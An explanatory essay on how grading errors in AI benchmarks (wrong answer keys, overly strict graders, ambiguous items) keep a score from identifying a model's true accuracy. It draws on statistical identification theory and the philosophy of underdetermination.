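# Whether benchmark scores can identify a model's capability when the grading rubric is uncertain

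## How a benchmark answer becomes a score

A benchmark for an AI model is a fixed set of questions or tasks together with a procedure for marking the answers. The result, usually reported as a percentage, depends on the marking as well as on the model, though readers take a higher percentage to mean a more able model. *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), an article from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes a benchmark question whose correct answer was "$5". The marking program counted "5 dollars" and "$5.00" as wrong, so a model that wrote "5 dollars" lost as much credit as if it had written "$6". Someone who sees only the lower score cannot tell whether a failed question shows a limit of the model or a fault in the marking.

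### From item to average

An item is one question or task in a benchmark. The model answers each item, and a grader gives a verdict on the answer by applying a rubric, the standard for which answers to accept. The grader may be a person, a program or another model. Researchers call a language model that grades answers a judge. The score is the average of the verdicts.

The simplest rubric is an answer key. In one item from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, Peter buys 20 popsicles at $0.25 each and 4 ice cream bars at $0.50 each, and the model has to give the total in dollars. The answer in the key is 7. The grader that Truong, Tu and colleagues examined in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) takes the last number in the response and checks whether it exactly matches the number in the key. A model that ends with "$7" gets a 1, but one that ends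 with "$7.00" gets a 0 because "7.00" does not match "7". In the 997-item set they used, that verdict moves the average by a tenth of a percentage point. The grader can also extract the wrong number if a model gives the right answer and then repeats a figure from the question in its closing sentence.

For programming tasks, the rubric is usually a set of software tests. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, takes its items from problems that developers reported and fixed in open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, then edits the code without seeing the tests. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the grader then runs tests that fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. It also runs tests that passed before and should still pass, to check that the edit did not break anything else in the project.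 The edit scores 1 if every test in both groups passes and 0 otherwise.

Some answers, such as a reply to an upset customer, have no single correct form. The rubric can then be a list of weighted criteria, and a judge decides whether the answer meets each one. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a refund case whose criteria include empathy with the customer's frustration, a clear explanation of the outcome, and a reply grounded in the policy the agent looked up. An evaluator may require the answer to meet every criterion, or only to achieve a combined score above some threshold.

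Suppose grounding has a weight of 5, explanation 3 and empathy 2, the pass mark is 7, and a reply meets all three criteria. If the judge overlooks the empathy, the reply scores 8 and still passes, but if it overlooks the grounding, the reply scores 5 and fails. The effect of a judge's mistake therefore depends on the weight of the criterion it misjudges. A judge may also grade the same answer differently on a second reading, unlike a program that compares text.

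Evaluators also choose how to average results, because models vary from run to run and evaluators often collect several attempts per item. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, tested models on six physics benchmarks with four attempts at most items. On the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-written academic questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 47.3% over the four attempts under the original marking and had at least one accepted answer on 55.9% of the items. Both figures summarise the same kind of verdict, so a reader comparing two models needs to know which one each developer reported.

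### Accepted answers and correct answers

The observed score, p, is the share of a model's answers that the grader accepts. The true accuracy, θ (theta), is the share that are correct by the benchmark's intended standard. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses these symbols and relates p to θ through the grader's error rates. Sensitivity, q1, is the probability that the grader accepts a correct answer. Specificity, q0, is the probability that it rejects an incorrect one. Medical testing uses the same terms for how often a test detects a disease in people who have it and how often it clears people who don't.

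An invented set of 100 answers shows how the quantities fit together.

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Incorrect answers | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

The model answered 80 of 100 items correctly, so θ is 0.80, but its observed score p is 0.62. The grader accepted 60 of the 80 correct answers, a sensitivity of 0.75, and rejected 18 of the 20 incorrect answers, a specificity of 0.90. Each of the 20 false rejections (correct answers the grader rejected) lowers p by 0.01, and each of the 2 false acceptances (incorrect answers it accepted) raises p by 0.01, which gives 0.80 − 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.62.

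The general relation is

p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)·(1 − q0).

The term θ·q1 is the share of answers that are correct and accepted, and (1 − θ)·(1 − q0) is the share that are incorrect but accepted. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) uses the same equation to point out that the fraction of accepted answers estimates p, and is an unbiased estimate of θ only when the judge is perfect. Using ten thousand answers instead of one hundred would give a more precise estimate of p but would not change the difference between p and θ.

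Whether a score is too low or too high depends on the model's true accuracy as well as on the grader. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a judge that rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of incorrect ones. For a model with a true accuracy of 75%, false rejections lower the score by 7.5 points and false acceptances raise it by 7.5, so the score is exactly right even though 15 in 100 verdicts are wrong. The score is too high for models below 75%, because they give more incorrect answers that the judge can accept, and too low for models above 75%. With this judge, a model whose true accuracy is 30% would score 48% and one at 95% would score 87%, so a real difference of 65 points would appear as 39.

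The grader's error rates also depend on the model being graded. The GSM8K program rejects more correct answers from a model that habitually writes "$7.00" than from one that writes "$7", so its sensitivity differs between the two models even if they are equally good at arithmetic.

Evaluators infer a model's capability, meaning what it is able to do, from its true accuracy. The two differ because even a perfect count of correct answers covers only the items on the test.

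### Where the marking goes wrong

Grading problems have three sources, and each needs a different remedy. The rubric may depart from the standard the benchmark's makers intended, the grader may misapply a sound rubric, or the intended standard may not determine how to grade the answer. Truong and colleagues used statistical patterns in many models' answers to find suspect items. They divide the flawed ones into incorrect answer keys, grading issues and ambiguous questions, which correspond fairly well to these three sources.

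A wrong answer key is the clearest departure from the intended standard. One item in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, asks which of four options is not a classic security property. The classic properties are confidentiality, integrity and availability, so the right choice is "correctness", but the key lists "availability". Every model that answers correctly therefore gets a 0, and every model that picks "availability" gets a 1. A better grader would not help, because the existing one already applies the key faithfully. Items written by experts can contain such errors too. Ansari and colleagues report that the reference solution to a Humanity's Last Exam item about the apparent angles between stars has correct algebra but a wrong final step.

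Software tests depart from the standard when they check for things the task description does not require. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. The task is to make type hints appear in the diagrams that pylint draws. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the problem report. A working repair that uses another function name fails with an import error before any test of its behaviour can run. In an item from sympy, a mathematics library, the tests cover three separate defects, but the task description covers only one.

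One item in the original SWE-bench is based on a report that a setting in the scikit-learn library has no effect. OpenAI explained in 2024 that, to pass, a model had to make the code issue a deprecation warning in the exact words the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not see.

Tests can also check too little. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the later benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, lists both overly strict tests and low-coverage tests, which let incomplete fixes pass. Judges also accept wrong answers. On one item in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, any reply that mentioned consulting a professional counted as correct, regardless of its other content. Truong and colleagues class this as a grading issue, but they also describe the judge's instructions as erratic, so one could equally blame the rubric.

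A grader misapplies a sound rubric when the answer key and the model's answer are both right but the grader fails to match them. "$7.00" is one example. Another is an item in PHYBench, a physics benchmark, that asks for the tension in a rope tied around three balls of weight P with a fourth resting on top. The reference answer is √6·P/18, and the model wrote P/(3√6). Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's fraction by √6 gives the reference answer, but a grader that measures how far apart two expressions are scored the model's answer as zero.

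Some of these faults are ordinary programming bugs. *Scientific Agents* (2026) describes a biology benchmark whose grading code rewrote sample names with an underscore in one place and looked for names without one in another. The researchers ran 313 prepared test cases and found this bug and a second one, a search pattern that was too permissive. They fixed both without changing any reference answers.

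Grading faults can far outnumber other faults. When Truong and colleagues inspected the first 100 GSM8K items, as marked on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, they judged about 30 to be flawed. About 93% of those were grading issues, while wrong answer keys and ambiguous wording each made up about 3%, or roughly one item. These proportions reflect that grader more than GSM8K itself. Many of the flawed items would have had no fault if the grader had treated "15.0" and "15" as the same number.

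Ambiguous items are harder to deal with. In another word problem, Abraham owns 80 square metres of land. He sells half for $50, later sells "another 1/4 of his land" for $30, and sells the rest at $3 per square metre. The answer key is based on a quarter of the remaining 40 square metres, which leaves 30 to sell and gives a total of $170. If the quarter refers to the original 80 square metres, only 20 are left and the total is $140. Both readings are reasonable. Research-level physics questions can be ambiguous too. An item in the benchmark CritPt requires calculating the energy of a magnetic system but doesn't specify how to represent the spins, and two common conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four. The expert who reviewed the item for Ansari and colleagues fixed it by stating the convention in the question.

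Cases like these affect true accuracy itself. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree on which answers are correct, or that a protocol chosen in advance resolves their disagreements. Without such an assumption, θ has no single value. If 78 answers out of 100 are correct on any reading and 4 more are correct on only one reading, true accuracy is 78% or 82% depending on the reading, and improving the grader cannot settle which. The difficulty arises differently for agents that act over many steps. Anthropic mentions a flight-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the task's designers had foreseen, but failed the item as written. Whether it should have passed depends on whether the designers meant to test service to the customer or adherence to the expected procedure.

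The three sources overlap. In CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, the grader penalised "96.12" because it expected 96.124991…. The fault could be that the rubric lacked a sensible tolerance, that the grader was too literal, or that the task did not specify the number of decimal places. Truong and colleagues classify an item on factoring 36 − 9x² as having a wrong answer key, but it could equally be called ambiguous, because three of the four options equal the expression and the question does not ask for a complete factorisation.

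Experts also have difficulty determining why an answer was rejected. Ansari and colleagues asked physics doctoral students to attribute rejected answers to the model, to the grader, or to a defect in the question or its reference solution. The students had all of the material and a preliminary review written by an AI. Of the 196 questions that two students reviewed independently, they disagreed on 56, which a third review then decided. In 34 of those disagreements, one student blamed the grader and the other blamed the question or its reference solution, so neither held the model responsible. In the other 22, about one in nine of the 196, one student attributed the failure to the model and the other did not.

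## Why one score cannot separate a weak model from a faulty rubric

The observed score p adds the correct answers that the grader accepts to the incorrect ones that it lets through:

p = q1·θ + (1 − q0)(1 − θ).

The sensitivity q1 and the specificity q0 both measure how often the grader's verdict agrees with the benchmark's intended standard. A correct answer that scores zero therefore lowers q1, whether the cause is a wrong answer key or a program that fails to match "$7.00" with "7".

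### One equation, three unknowns

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also writes the equation as p = (q0 + q1 − 1)·θ + (1 − q0), which is a straight line in θ. The line starts at 1 − q0, the score of a model that gets everything wrong, and ends at q1, the score of a model that gets everything right. An evaluator who knew both ends could calculate θ from p. A published score gives only p, which leaves one equation with three unknowns, θ, q0 and q1.

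Suppose a model scores 0.60 on 100 items. Each row below fits that score exactly.

| True accuracy θ | Sensitivity q1 | Specificity q0 | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted | Observed score p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 45 | 15 | 0.60 |

If the grading is perfect, the model got all 40 rejected answers wrong. If θ is 0.75, the rubric is too strict and 15 of the 40 rejected answers were correct. If θ is 0.50, the grader wrongly rejected 5 correct answers and wrongly accepted 15 incorrect ones, so the score overstates the model's capability. This difference matters when deciding what to fix, because correcting the grading would raise the score to 0.75 in the second case and lower it to 0.50 in the third.

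More extreme combinations also produce a score of 0.60. A model that answers everything correctly gets this score if the grader rejects 40% of correct answers, and a model that answers nothing correctly gets it if the grader accepts 60% of incorrect ones. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove the general result using a grader whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. If such a grader accepts 60% of answers, every model scores 0.60, so θ can be anything from 0 to 1 unless some assumption rules that grader out.

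### Observational equivalence

Statisticians and econometricians have standard terms for this situation, many of which go back to *The Identification of Structural Characteristics* (Koopmans and Reiersol, 1950). A structure is a complete specification of the hidden quantities and how they generate the data, so each row of the table is a structure. Two structures are observationally equivalent if they generate the same probability distribution for everything the investigator can observe. A quantity is identifiable, under a given set of assumptions, if it has the same value in every structure that fits those assumptions and is observationally equivalent to the true one.

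In all three rows, the number of accepted answers has the same distribution as the number of heads in 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The probability of any given number of acceptances is therefore the same in each row, so the rows are observationally equivalent. Because θ differs between the rows, it is not identifiable from the score, whereas p is the same in all three and is identifiable.

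Dufour and Hsiao (2008) give a simpler case of the same problem in *identification*, an entry in a dictionary of economics. Suppose repeated measurements centre on the difference between two unknown quantities, μ1 − μ2. The measurements determine the difference, say −4, but infinitely many pairs have that difference. With outside information, such as the knowledge that μ2 is three times μ1, we can work out that μ1 is 2 and μ2 is 6. Similarly, knowing that q1 is 0.80 and q0 is 1 would let us work out that θ is 0.75.

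The score cannot distinguish a hypothesis even from its near neighbours. Rothenberg (1971) showed in *Identification in Parametric Models* that, under mild conditions, nearby hypotheses can be distinguished exactly when the information matrix is nonsingular. This matrix records how sensitive the distribution of the data is to small changes in each parameter. It is singular when some combination of small changes has no first-order effect on that distribution. In the information matrix that Chen, Lu and colleagues derive for answers marked only by the judge, every row is a multiple of the same three numbers, so the matrix is singular. For example, starting from the third row of the table, if θ rises from 0.50 to 0.51 while q1 falls from 0.90 to about 0.888, the expected score is still 0.60.

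### What more items change

With 100 items, a score of 0.60 has a 95% margin of sampling error of about 10 percentage points. With 10,000 items, the margin is about 1 point. Adding items narrows the interval around p, but all three rows give p = 0.60, so none of them becomes less plausible.

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, describes this as the difference between statistical imprecision, which vanishes as the sample grows, and an identification problem, which persists however large the sample is. Better data may help with an identification problem. For a benchmark, this could be a set of answers that experts have also marked, or verdicts from additional graders.

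Chen, Rambachan and Tamer show that if an interval for θ is to contain the true value at least 95% of the time, whatever the grader's error rates, it must run from 0 to 1 in at least 90% of samples, regardless of sample size. A leaderboard entry of "60% ± 1" can therefore be a sound estimate of p and still be far from the share of correct answers.

Prior beliefs do not remove the difficulty either. Suppose someone considers perfect grading three times as likely as the strict grader in the second row. By Bayes' theorem, the odds after seeing the data equal the prior odds times the ratio of the data's probabilities under the two hypotheses. Because the hypotheses are equivalent, that ratio is exactly 1, and the odds are still three to one after ten thousand items. Dufour and Hsiao make the general point that a Bayesian can always compute an answer, but the data inform it only where the classical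 condition for identification holds.

### Assuming the grader is right

Reading a score as the share of correct answers assumes that q1 and q0 are both 1. Under that assumption, θ is identified and equals p. Koopmans and Reiersol argued that an assumption should rest on prior knowledge of the phenomenon, and possibly on simplicity, but never on the wish to make an interesting quantity identifiable. Prior knowledge of benchmarks gives little support for assuming perfect grading, since Truong and colleagues judged about 30 of the first 100 GSM8K items flawed.

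A score alone cannot show that the assumption of perfect grading is false, because perfect grading is compatible with every score from 0 to 1. A score can refute some other assumptions about a grader. For example, if q1 is exactly 0.80 and q0 exactly 0.90, every model's expected score lies between 0.10 and 0.80, so a score of 0.85 on a large test would show that at least one of the two figures is wrong.

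Some graders cannot grade every case correctly, even in principle. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) considers a grader that cannot tell apart two test cases that need different answers. For example, two physics items might have identical wording but different diagrams, so that the answer is 5 newtons for the first and 10 newtons for the second. A judge that receives only the text of the question and the reply has to give the reply "5 newtons" the same verdict on both items. If it accepts the reply, it is wrong about the second item, and if it rejects it, it is wrong about the first. A judge that also receives the reference answers can avoid the error if it notices that they differ.

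Mahran's result guarantees that the grader will misjudge some possible reply. The effect on q1 or q0 depends on how many benchmark items have such a reply and whether models give it. An evaluator who knows that a grader has this weakness has reason to reject q1 = q0 = 1, but still needs to know how far below 1 the rates might be.

### Bounds on true accuracy

An evaluator who cannot justify exact error rates may still be able to justify limits on them, which give a range of answers instead of a single one. Manski calls a quantity partially identified when the data and assumptions rule out some of its conceivable values but leave more than one. The remaining values form the identified set. Isolated results of this kind date back at least to 1934, when the economist Ragnar Frisch bounded the slope of a regression line under measurement error, but a systematic theory developed only in the 1990s.

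Suppose the grader accepts at least 80% of correct answers and rejects at least 90% of incorrect ones, and the observed score is 0.60. The model's true accuracy, θ, is highest if the grader accepted only 80% of the correct answers and none of the incorrect ones. Then 0.80·θ = 0.60, which gives θ = 0.75. θ is lowest if the grader accepted every correct answer and 10% of the incorrect ones. Then θ + 0.10·(1 − θ) = 0.60, which gives θ ≈ 0.56. The identified set for θ therefore runs from about 0.56 to 0.75.

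Chen, Rambachan and Tamer give the general formula. If q1 is at least a and q0 is at least b, then

(p + b − 1)/b ≤ θ ≤ p/a,

with the lower limit raised to 0 if it is negative and the upper limit reduced to 1 if it is larger. They also prove that the bounds are sharp for yes-or-no verdicts, meaning that every value in the range is possible and nothing short of further data or assumptions can narrow it. The next table applies the formula, and its limiting cases, to a score of 0.60.

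| Assumption about the grader | Identified set for θ |
|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 |
| No worse than chance (q1 + q0 ≥ 1) | 0 to 1 |
| q1 ≥ 0.80 only | 0 to 0.75 |
| q0 ≥ 0.90 only | 0.56 to 1 |
| q1 ≥ 0.80 and q0 ≥ 0.90 | 0.56 to 0.75 |
| q1 ≥ 0.90 and q0 ≥ 0.95 | 0.58 to 0.67 |
| q1 = q0 = 1 | 0.60 |

A floor on sensitivity limits how many correct answers the grader can have rejected, which puts an upper bound on θ. That bound is needed to show that a model lacks an ability. Showing that the model has the ability requires a lower bound on θ. A floor on specificity provides one by limiting how many accepted answers can be incorrect.

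Assuming that the grader is "no worse than chance" does not help identify the model's capability. The assumption means that the grader accepts correct answers at least as often as incorrect ones, so it could still accept both 60% of the time. Assuming that the grader is strictly better than chance does not help either, because the difference between the two rates could be arbitrarily small.

Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" holds that an inference becomes less credible as its assumptions become stronger. The table shows this tradeoff for one score. An evaluator who reports 0.58 to 0.67 instead of 0.56 to 0.75 assumes more about the grader and needs better evidence, usually from expert-marked answers.

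Larger tests still help somewhat. Allowing for sampling error in p widens the range from 0.56–0.75 to roughly 0.45–0.87 with 100 items, but only to about 0.54–0.76 with 10,000. Beyond that, adding items barely narrows the range, while knowing more about the grader can still narrow it considerably.

The choice of which quantity to bound also matters. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) applies partial identification to early COVID-19 data. It places limits on the tests' sensitivity rather than on their predictive value, the chance that a test result is right. Limits on predictive value carry hidden assumptions about how common the infection is. The same problem arises with graders. A grader with q1 = 0.80 and q0 = 0.90 is right about 97% of the answers it accepts from a model with θ = 0.80, but only about 67% of those it accepts from a model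 with θ = 0.20. Assuming in advance that at least 90% of accepted answers are correct therefore partly assumes that the model is good.

### Whether rankings survive

Many readers of a leaderboard care more about which model is better than about the exact percentages, and a common defence of imperfect grading is that it affects every model alike. If q1 and q0 really are the same for models A and B, the defence works. Subtracting one score equation from the other cancels the term 1 − q0 and leaves

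p_A − p_B = (q1 + q0 − 1)·(θ_A − θ_B).

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* uses the name Youden's J for the factor q1 + q0 − 1. When J is positive, the better model has the higher expected score. When J is zero, all models have the same expected score. J is negative if the grader accepts incorrect answers more often than correct ones, and the order then reverses. So the order of two models can be identifiable even though neither model's accuracy is.

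The size of the lead is less certain. With q1 at least 0.80 and q0 at least 0.90, J lies between 0.70 and 1, so an observed lead of 10 points means a true lead of between 10 and about 14. A weak grader can make a lead hard to detect. If J is 0.2, a true lead of 5 points shrinks to 1, and detecting it takes roughly 25 times as many items as with a perfect grader, because sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of items.

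The defence fails when the grader's error rates differ between models. Suppose specificity is 1 for both models. One has θ = 0.80 but often formats its answers in a way the grader rejects, so its q1 is 0.75 and it scores 0.60. The other has θ = 0.65 but formats its answers more conventionally, so its q1 is 0.95 and it scores about 0.62. The weaker model scores higher, and a larger test would make its lead look more certain.

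Correcting both scores with one shared pair of error rates cannot fix this, because as long as the assumed J is positive, the correction shifts and stretches all scores in the same way and keeps their order. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the error that remains. When specificity is 1, it equals θ(s − s₀)/s₀, where s is the model's own sensitivity and s₀ is the shared one. With a shared sensitivity of 0.85, the stronger model's corrected accuracy is about 9.4 points too low and the weaker model's is about 7.6 points too high. The order reverses whenever the errors favour the weaker model by more than the true gap between the models, and here they favour it by 17 points when the true gap is 15.

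In practice, a judge's errors can reverse the ranking of two models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* compares two small models on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. Gemma 3 12B answered 76.6% correctly and Qwen 2.5 7B answered 71.8% correctly, but the judge, Mistral Large, accepted 69.9% of Gemma's answers and 82.6% of Qwen's. It accepted an estimated 75% of Gemma's correct answers and 99% of Qwen's. A second judge also ranked Qwen higher. Correcting both models' scores with error rates measured on Qwen alone widened Qwen's false lead under Mistral Large from about 13 points to 33.

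The judges in that experiment saw each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Some of Gemma's rejected answers may have had the correct letter but reasoning that deserved to fail. The experiment is good evidence that error rates can differ greatly between models, but weaker evidence about how often a judge that sees the whole answer would reverse a ranking.

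A grader can also rank models correctly while grading them badly. On the law questions from the same benchmark, Mistral Large put Gemma ahead by 2.5 points, almost exactly the true gap of 2.6. But it scored the two models at 72% and 70% when their true accuracies were 33% and 31%. J was below 0.2 for both models, so the same error rates for both would have reduced the measured gap to about half a point. The measured gap was close to the true one because large errors happened to cancel.

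Hiding the models' names from the judge does not ensure equal treatment, because the answers still differ. The problem may be worse for agents, whose judges read long records of actions. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent runs with expert labels, in which three judges had sensitivities between 0.84 and 0.88 on the shortest third of runs and between 0.18 and 0.48 on the longest third. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun the analysis and do not claim that length itself causes the drop. Still, with judges like these, an agent that succeeds by taking many steps could rank below a less able agent that works quickly.

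When sensitivity and specificity may differ between models but have known floors, Ameur and colleagues recommend reporting a set of possible ranks for each model. One model is certainly ahead of another only if its lowest possible accuracy exceeds the other's highest. Suppose three models score 0.80, 0.62 and 0.60, and the floors are 0.80 for sensitivity and 0.90 for specificity. Leaving sampling error aside, the identified sets for their accuracies are about 0.778 to 1, 0.578 to 0.775, and 0.556 to 0.75. The first model ranks first for any error rates these floors allow, but the other two could each be second or third.

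Nothing makes the midpoint of a model's range more likely than any other value, so there is no good reason to rank models by their midpoints, even though this would restore a single order. Ameur and colleagues tested midpoint ranking in 1,000 simulations in which the true accuracies lay slightly off the centre of their ranges. It never gave the exact ranking, while the sets of possible ranks contained every model's true rank each time.

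## What the philosophy of underdetermination adds

A score of 0.60 could come from a model that answers 60% of the items correctly and is graded perfectly, or from one that answers 75% correctly but is graded too strictly. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, meaning that the available evidence does not determine what to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* introduces the idea with a shopping example. If someone spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each, we know they did not buy six oranges, but we cannot tell whether they bought, for example, one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples.

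Statisticians can work out what unlimited data of one kind would establish. Philosophers have also asked which belief it is reasonable to change when a prediction fails, and whether another kind of evidence could resolve the question.

### Duhem's argument

The classic argument comes from Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1954 in English). It has three steps:

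1. A hypothesis implies nothing observable by itself. Physicists derive a prediction from the hypothesis together with auxiliary hypotheses, which are background assumptions about instruments, surrounding conditions and other theories.
2. If the prediction turns out to be false, at least one statement in the group is false.
3. The failed prediction does not show which one.

Suppose that H, A1 and A2 together imply the observation O. If O does not occur, we can deduce that at least one of the three is false, but not which one.

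Duhem applied this to an experiment on light. If light consists of particles, the theory of the time predicted that it would travel faster in water than in air. If it consists of waves, it should travel slower. The physicist Foucault compared the two speeds and found that light travels slower in water. Some took this to refute the particle theory, but Duhem pointed out that its prediction also relied on assumptions about how water and air act on the particles. He thought physicists who wanted to keep the particle theory could have changed those assumptions to fit the experiment.

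On a benchmark, such a prediction is that a capable model would match the key on a given item. In the GSM8K problem about popsicles and ice cream bars, the hypothesis that the model can do arithmetic with prices predicts an accepted answer only if several other things are also true. The 7 in the key must be the right total, and the question must have only one reasonable reading. The model must have received the whole question and must not have made a chance error on this run. The grading program must also accept the right total however the model writes it.

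If the program returns a 0, at least one of these assumptions is false. For the model that wrote "$7.00", only the assumption about the program was false. For a model that correctly answered the MMLU question about security properties, the false assumption was that the key is right. A model that cannot multiply 20 by $0.25 would also get a 0.

### Uranus and Mercury

Blaming an auxiliary assumption has led to major discoveries, even though it can look like an excuse. In the nineteenth century, Newton's mechanics failed to predict the orbit of Uranus. Astronomers kept the mechanics and questioned the assumption that the solar system had only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth planet would have to be to disturb Uranus in the observed way, and this led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846.

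Mercury's orbit also departed from the predictions. The point where the planet comes closest to the sun was advancing in a way that Newton's mechanics could not explain. Astronomers again proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun. This time there was no such planet, and Einstein's general theory of relativity later explained the discrepancy.

So neither always keeping the hypothesis nor always giving it up is a safe rule. The two cases involved the same theory, the same kind of discrepancy and the same proposed remedy, but astronomers found different things when they looked. Duhem hoped that scientists' good sense would tell them when to abandon a hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that this helps much, since the same strategy succeeded in one case and failed in the other.

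A claim that a benchmark's key is wrong can be checked in a similar way, by working through the problem again. Doing this for the Humanity's Last Exam item about the angles between stars exposed a wrong final step in the reference solution. For another item, it may confirm the key and show that the model was wrong. Finding a wrong key removes one piece of evidence against a model but does not show that the model is capable, just as Neptune's discovery did not prove Newton's theory.

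### Two kinds of underdetermination

Duhem's argument concerns which of a set of beliefs to give up when a prediction fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this problem holist underdetermination, because it arises when hypotheses can be tested only as a group. In contrastive underdetermination, the problem is deciding which of several rival theories a body of evidence supports. Curve fitting is the usual illustration. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and each new point eliminates infinitely many of them but leaves infinitely many others.

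One of these problems can occur without the other. Someone who knows exactly which belief to blame for a failed prediction may still face several rival replacements. Duhem pointed out that even if Foucault's experiment had refuted the particle theory of light outright, light might have been neither particles nor waves.

Underdetermination can also be transient or permanent. It is transient if further evidence could decide the question, and permanent if no possible evidence could. A benchmark evaluator needs to know which applies to decide whether to look for more evidence.

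### How far one can defend a hypothesis

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's point from physics to all knowledge. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), he described a person's beliefs as a connected web that meets experience only at its edges. If someone believes there are brick houses on Elm Street and sees none there, they can give up the belief, or they can decide that they are on another street, that brick looks different from what they thought, or that they are hallucinating. Quine concluded that a person can hold any statement true "come what may" by changing enough of the others, even the laws of logic. He thought people prefer simple revisions that disturb as little of the web as possible.

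A determined supporter of a model could use the same freedom to explain away a low score. If the model scores 3 out of 100 on an arithmetic test, it is logically possible that all its answers were correct and the answer key was wrong for 97 items.

Larry Laudan's *Demystifying Underdetermination* (1990) argues that such examples prove very little, because people who draw dramatic conclusions from underdetermination confuse what is logically possible with what is reasonable. Quine's claim that any statement can be held true "come what may" is correct but uninteresting if it means only that people are psychologically able to keep a belief against overwhelming evidence. Quine gave no argument that doing so is always rational.

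Laudan distinguished two meanings of "reconciling" a theory with awkward evidence. The first is making the theory logically compatible with the evidence by deleting whichever auxiliary assumption led to the false prediction. This always works, but the theory usually then explains less, because the deleted assumption helped to explain other observations too. The second is replacing the assumption with a new one from which the actual observation follows. This is much harder, and nobody has proved that a suitable replacement always exists.

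The difference matters when someone disputes a benchmark result. Saying "perhaps the key is wrong" only deletes an assumption, and it also weakens the evidence from items the model passed, since the same people wrote those keys. Properly replacing the assumption means saying what the right answer is and why the key has a different one. For the MMLU item, someone can show that "availability" is a classic security property and "correctness" is not, so the key would reject a correct answer, and the observed 0 follows. For the arithmetic test, the supporter would need 97 such explanations.

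Laudan also distinguished a weaker claim, that every theory has at least one equally well-supported rival, from a stronger one, that all its rivals are equally well supported. The arguments for underdetermination give at most some support to the weaker claim, but their more sweeping conclusions need the stronger one. Similarly, many combinations of ability and grading fit a score of 0.60, but they need not be equally credible. A program that grades by comparing text may quite plausibly reject one correct answer in five. It is much less plausible that the program accepts 60% of answers regardless of their content, although either behavior could produce the same score.

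Defenders of Quine reply that the rules of good reasoning Laudan uses to rule out unreasonable revisions are themselves part of the web of belief, and so are open to revision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that each revised web is then likely to look rational by its own rules, so there may be no neutral way to compare them.

This is a serious problem for a general theory of knowledge, but it has little effect on most disputes about benchmarks. People who dispute the total for the popsicles accept the same arithmetic and the same rules of evidence, so Laudan's advice works for them. The reply is stronger when the disagreement is about the standard itself. Someone who thinks a flight-booking agent should serve the customer and someone who thinks it should follow the expected procedure will judge the same answer by different rules.

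### Whether the equivalence lasts

Bas van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980) contains the best-known case of theories that no evidence could decide between. Newton's mechanics makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or moving at a constant velocity. Adding "the universe is at rest" to the mechanics gives one theory, and adding any particular velocity gives another that agrees with it on everything observable.

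Van Fraassen held that science should aim only for theories whose claims about observable things are all true. An evaluator could coherently report only that a grader accepted 60% of a model's answers, without saying how many were correct, but van Fraassen's view does not require this caution. Experts can usually tell whether an answer is correct by reading it and working through the problem, so the difference between a weak model and a faulty rubric has observable consequences.

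*Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence* defines two theories as empirically equivalent if they share all the consequences that can be stated in purely observational terms. The hypotheses that could explain a score of 0.60 are equivalent only with respect to one kind of data, the grader's verdicts, so they are not empirically equivalent by that definition.

Laudan and the philosopher Jarrett Leplin made a related point about science in general in 1991. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they argued that whether two theories are empirically equivalent depends on what scientists can observe and which auxiliary assumptions they use to derive predictions. Both change as scientists develop new instruments and learn more, so theories that are equivalent today may make different predictions later. Laudan and Leplin also argued that evidence can support a theory without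 being one of its consequences. If a general theory implies two hypotheses, for instance, evidence for one can support the general theory and, through it, the other.

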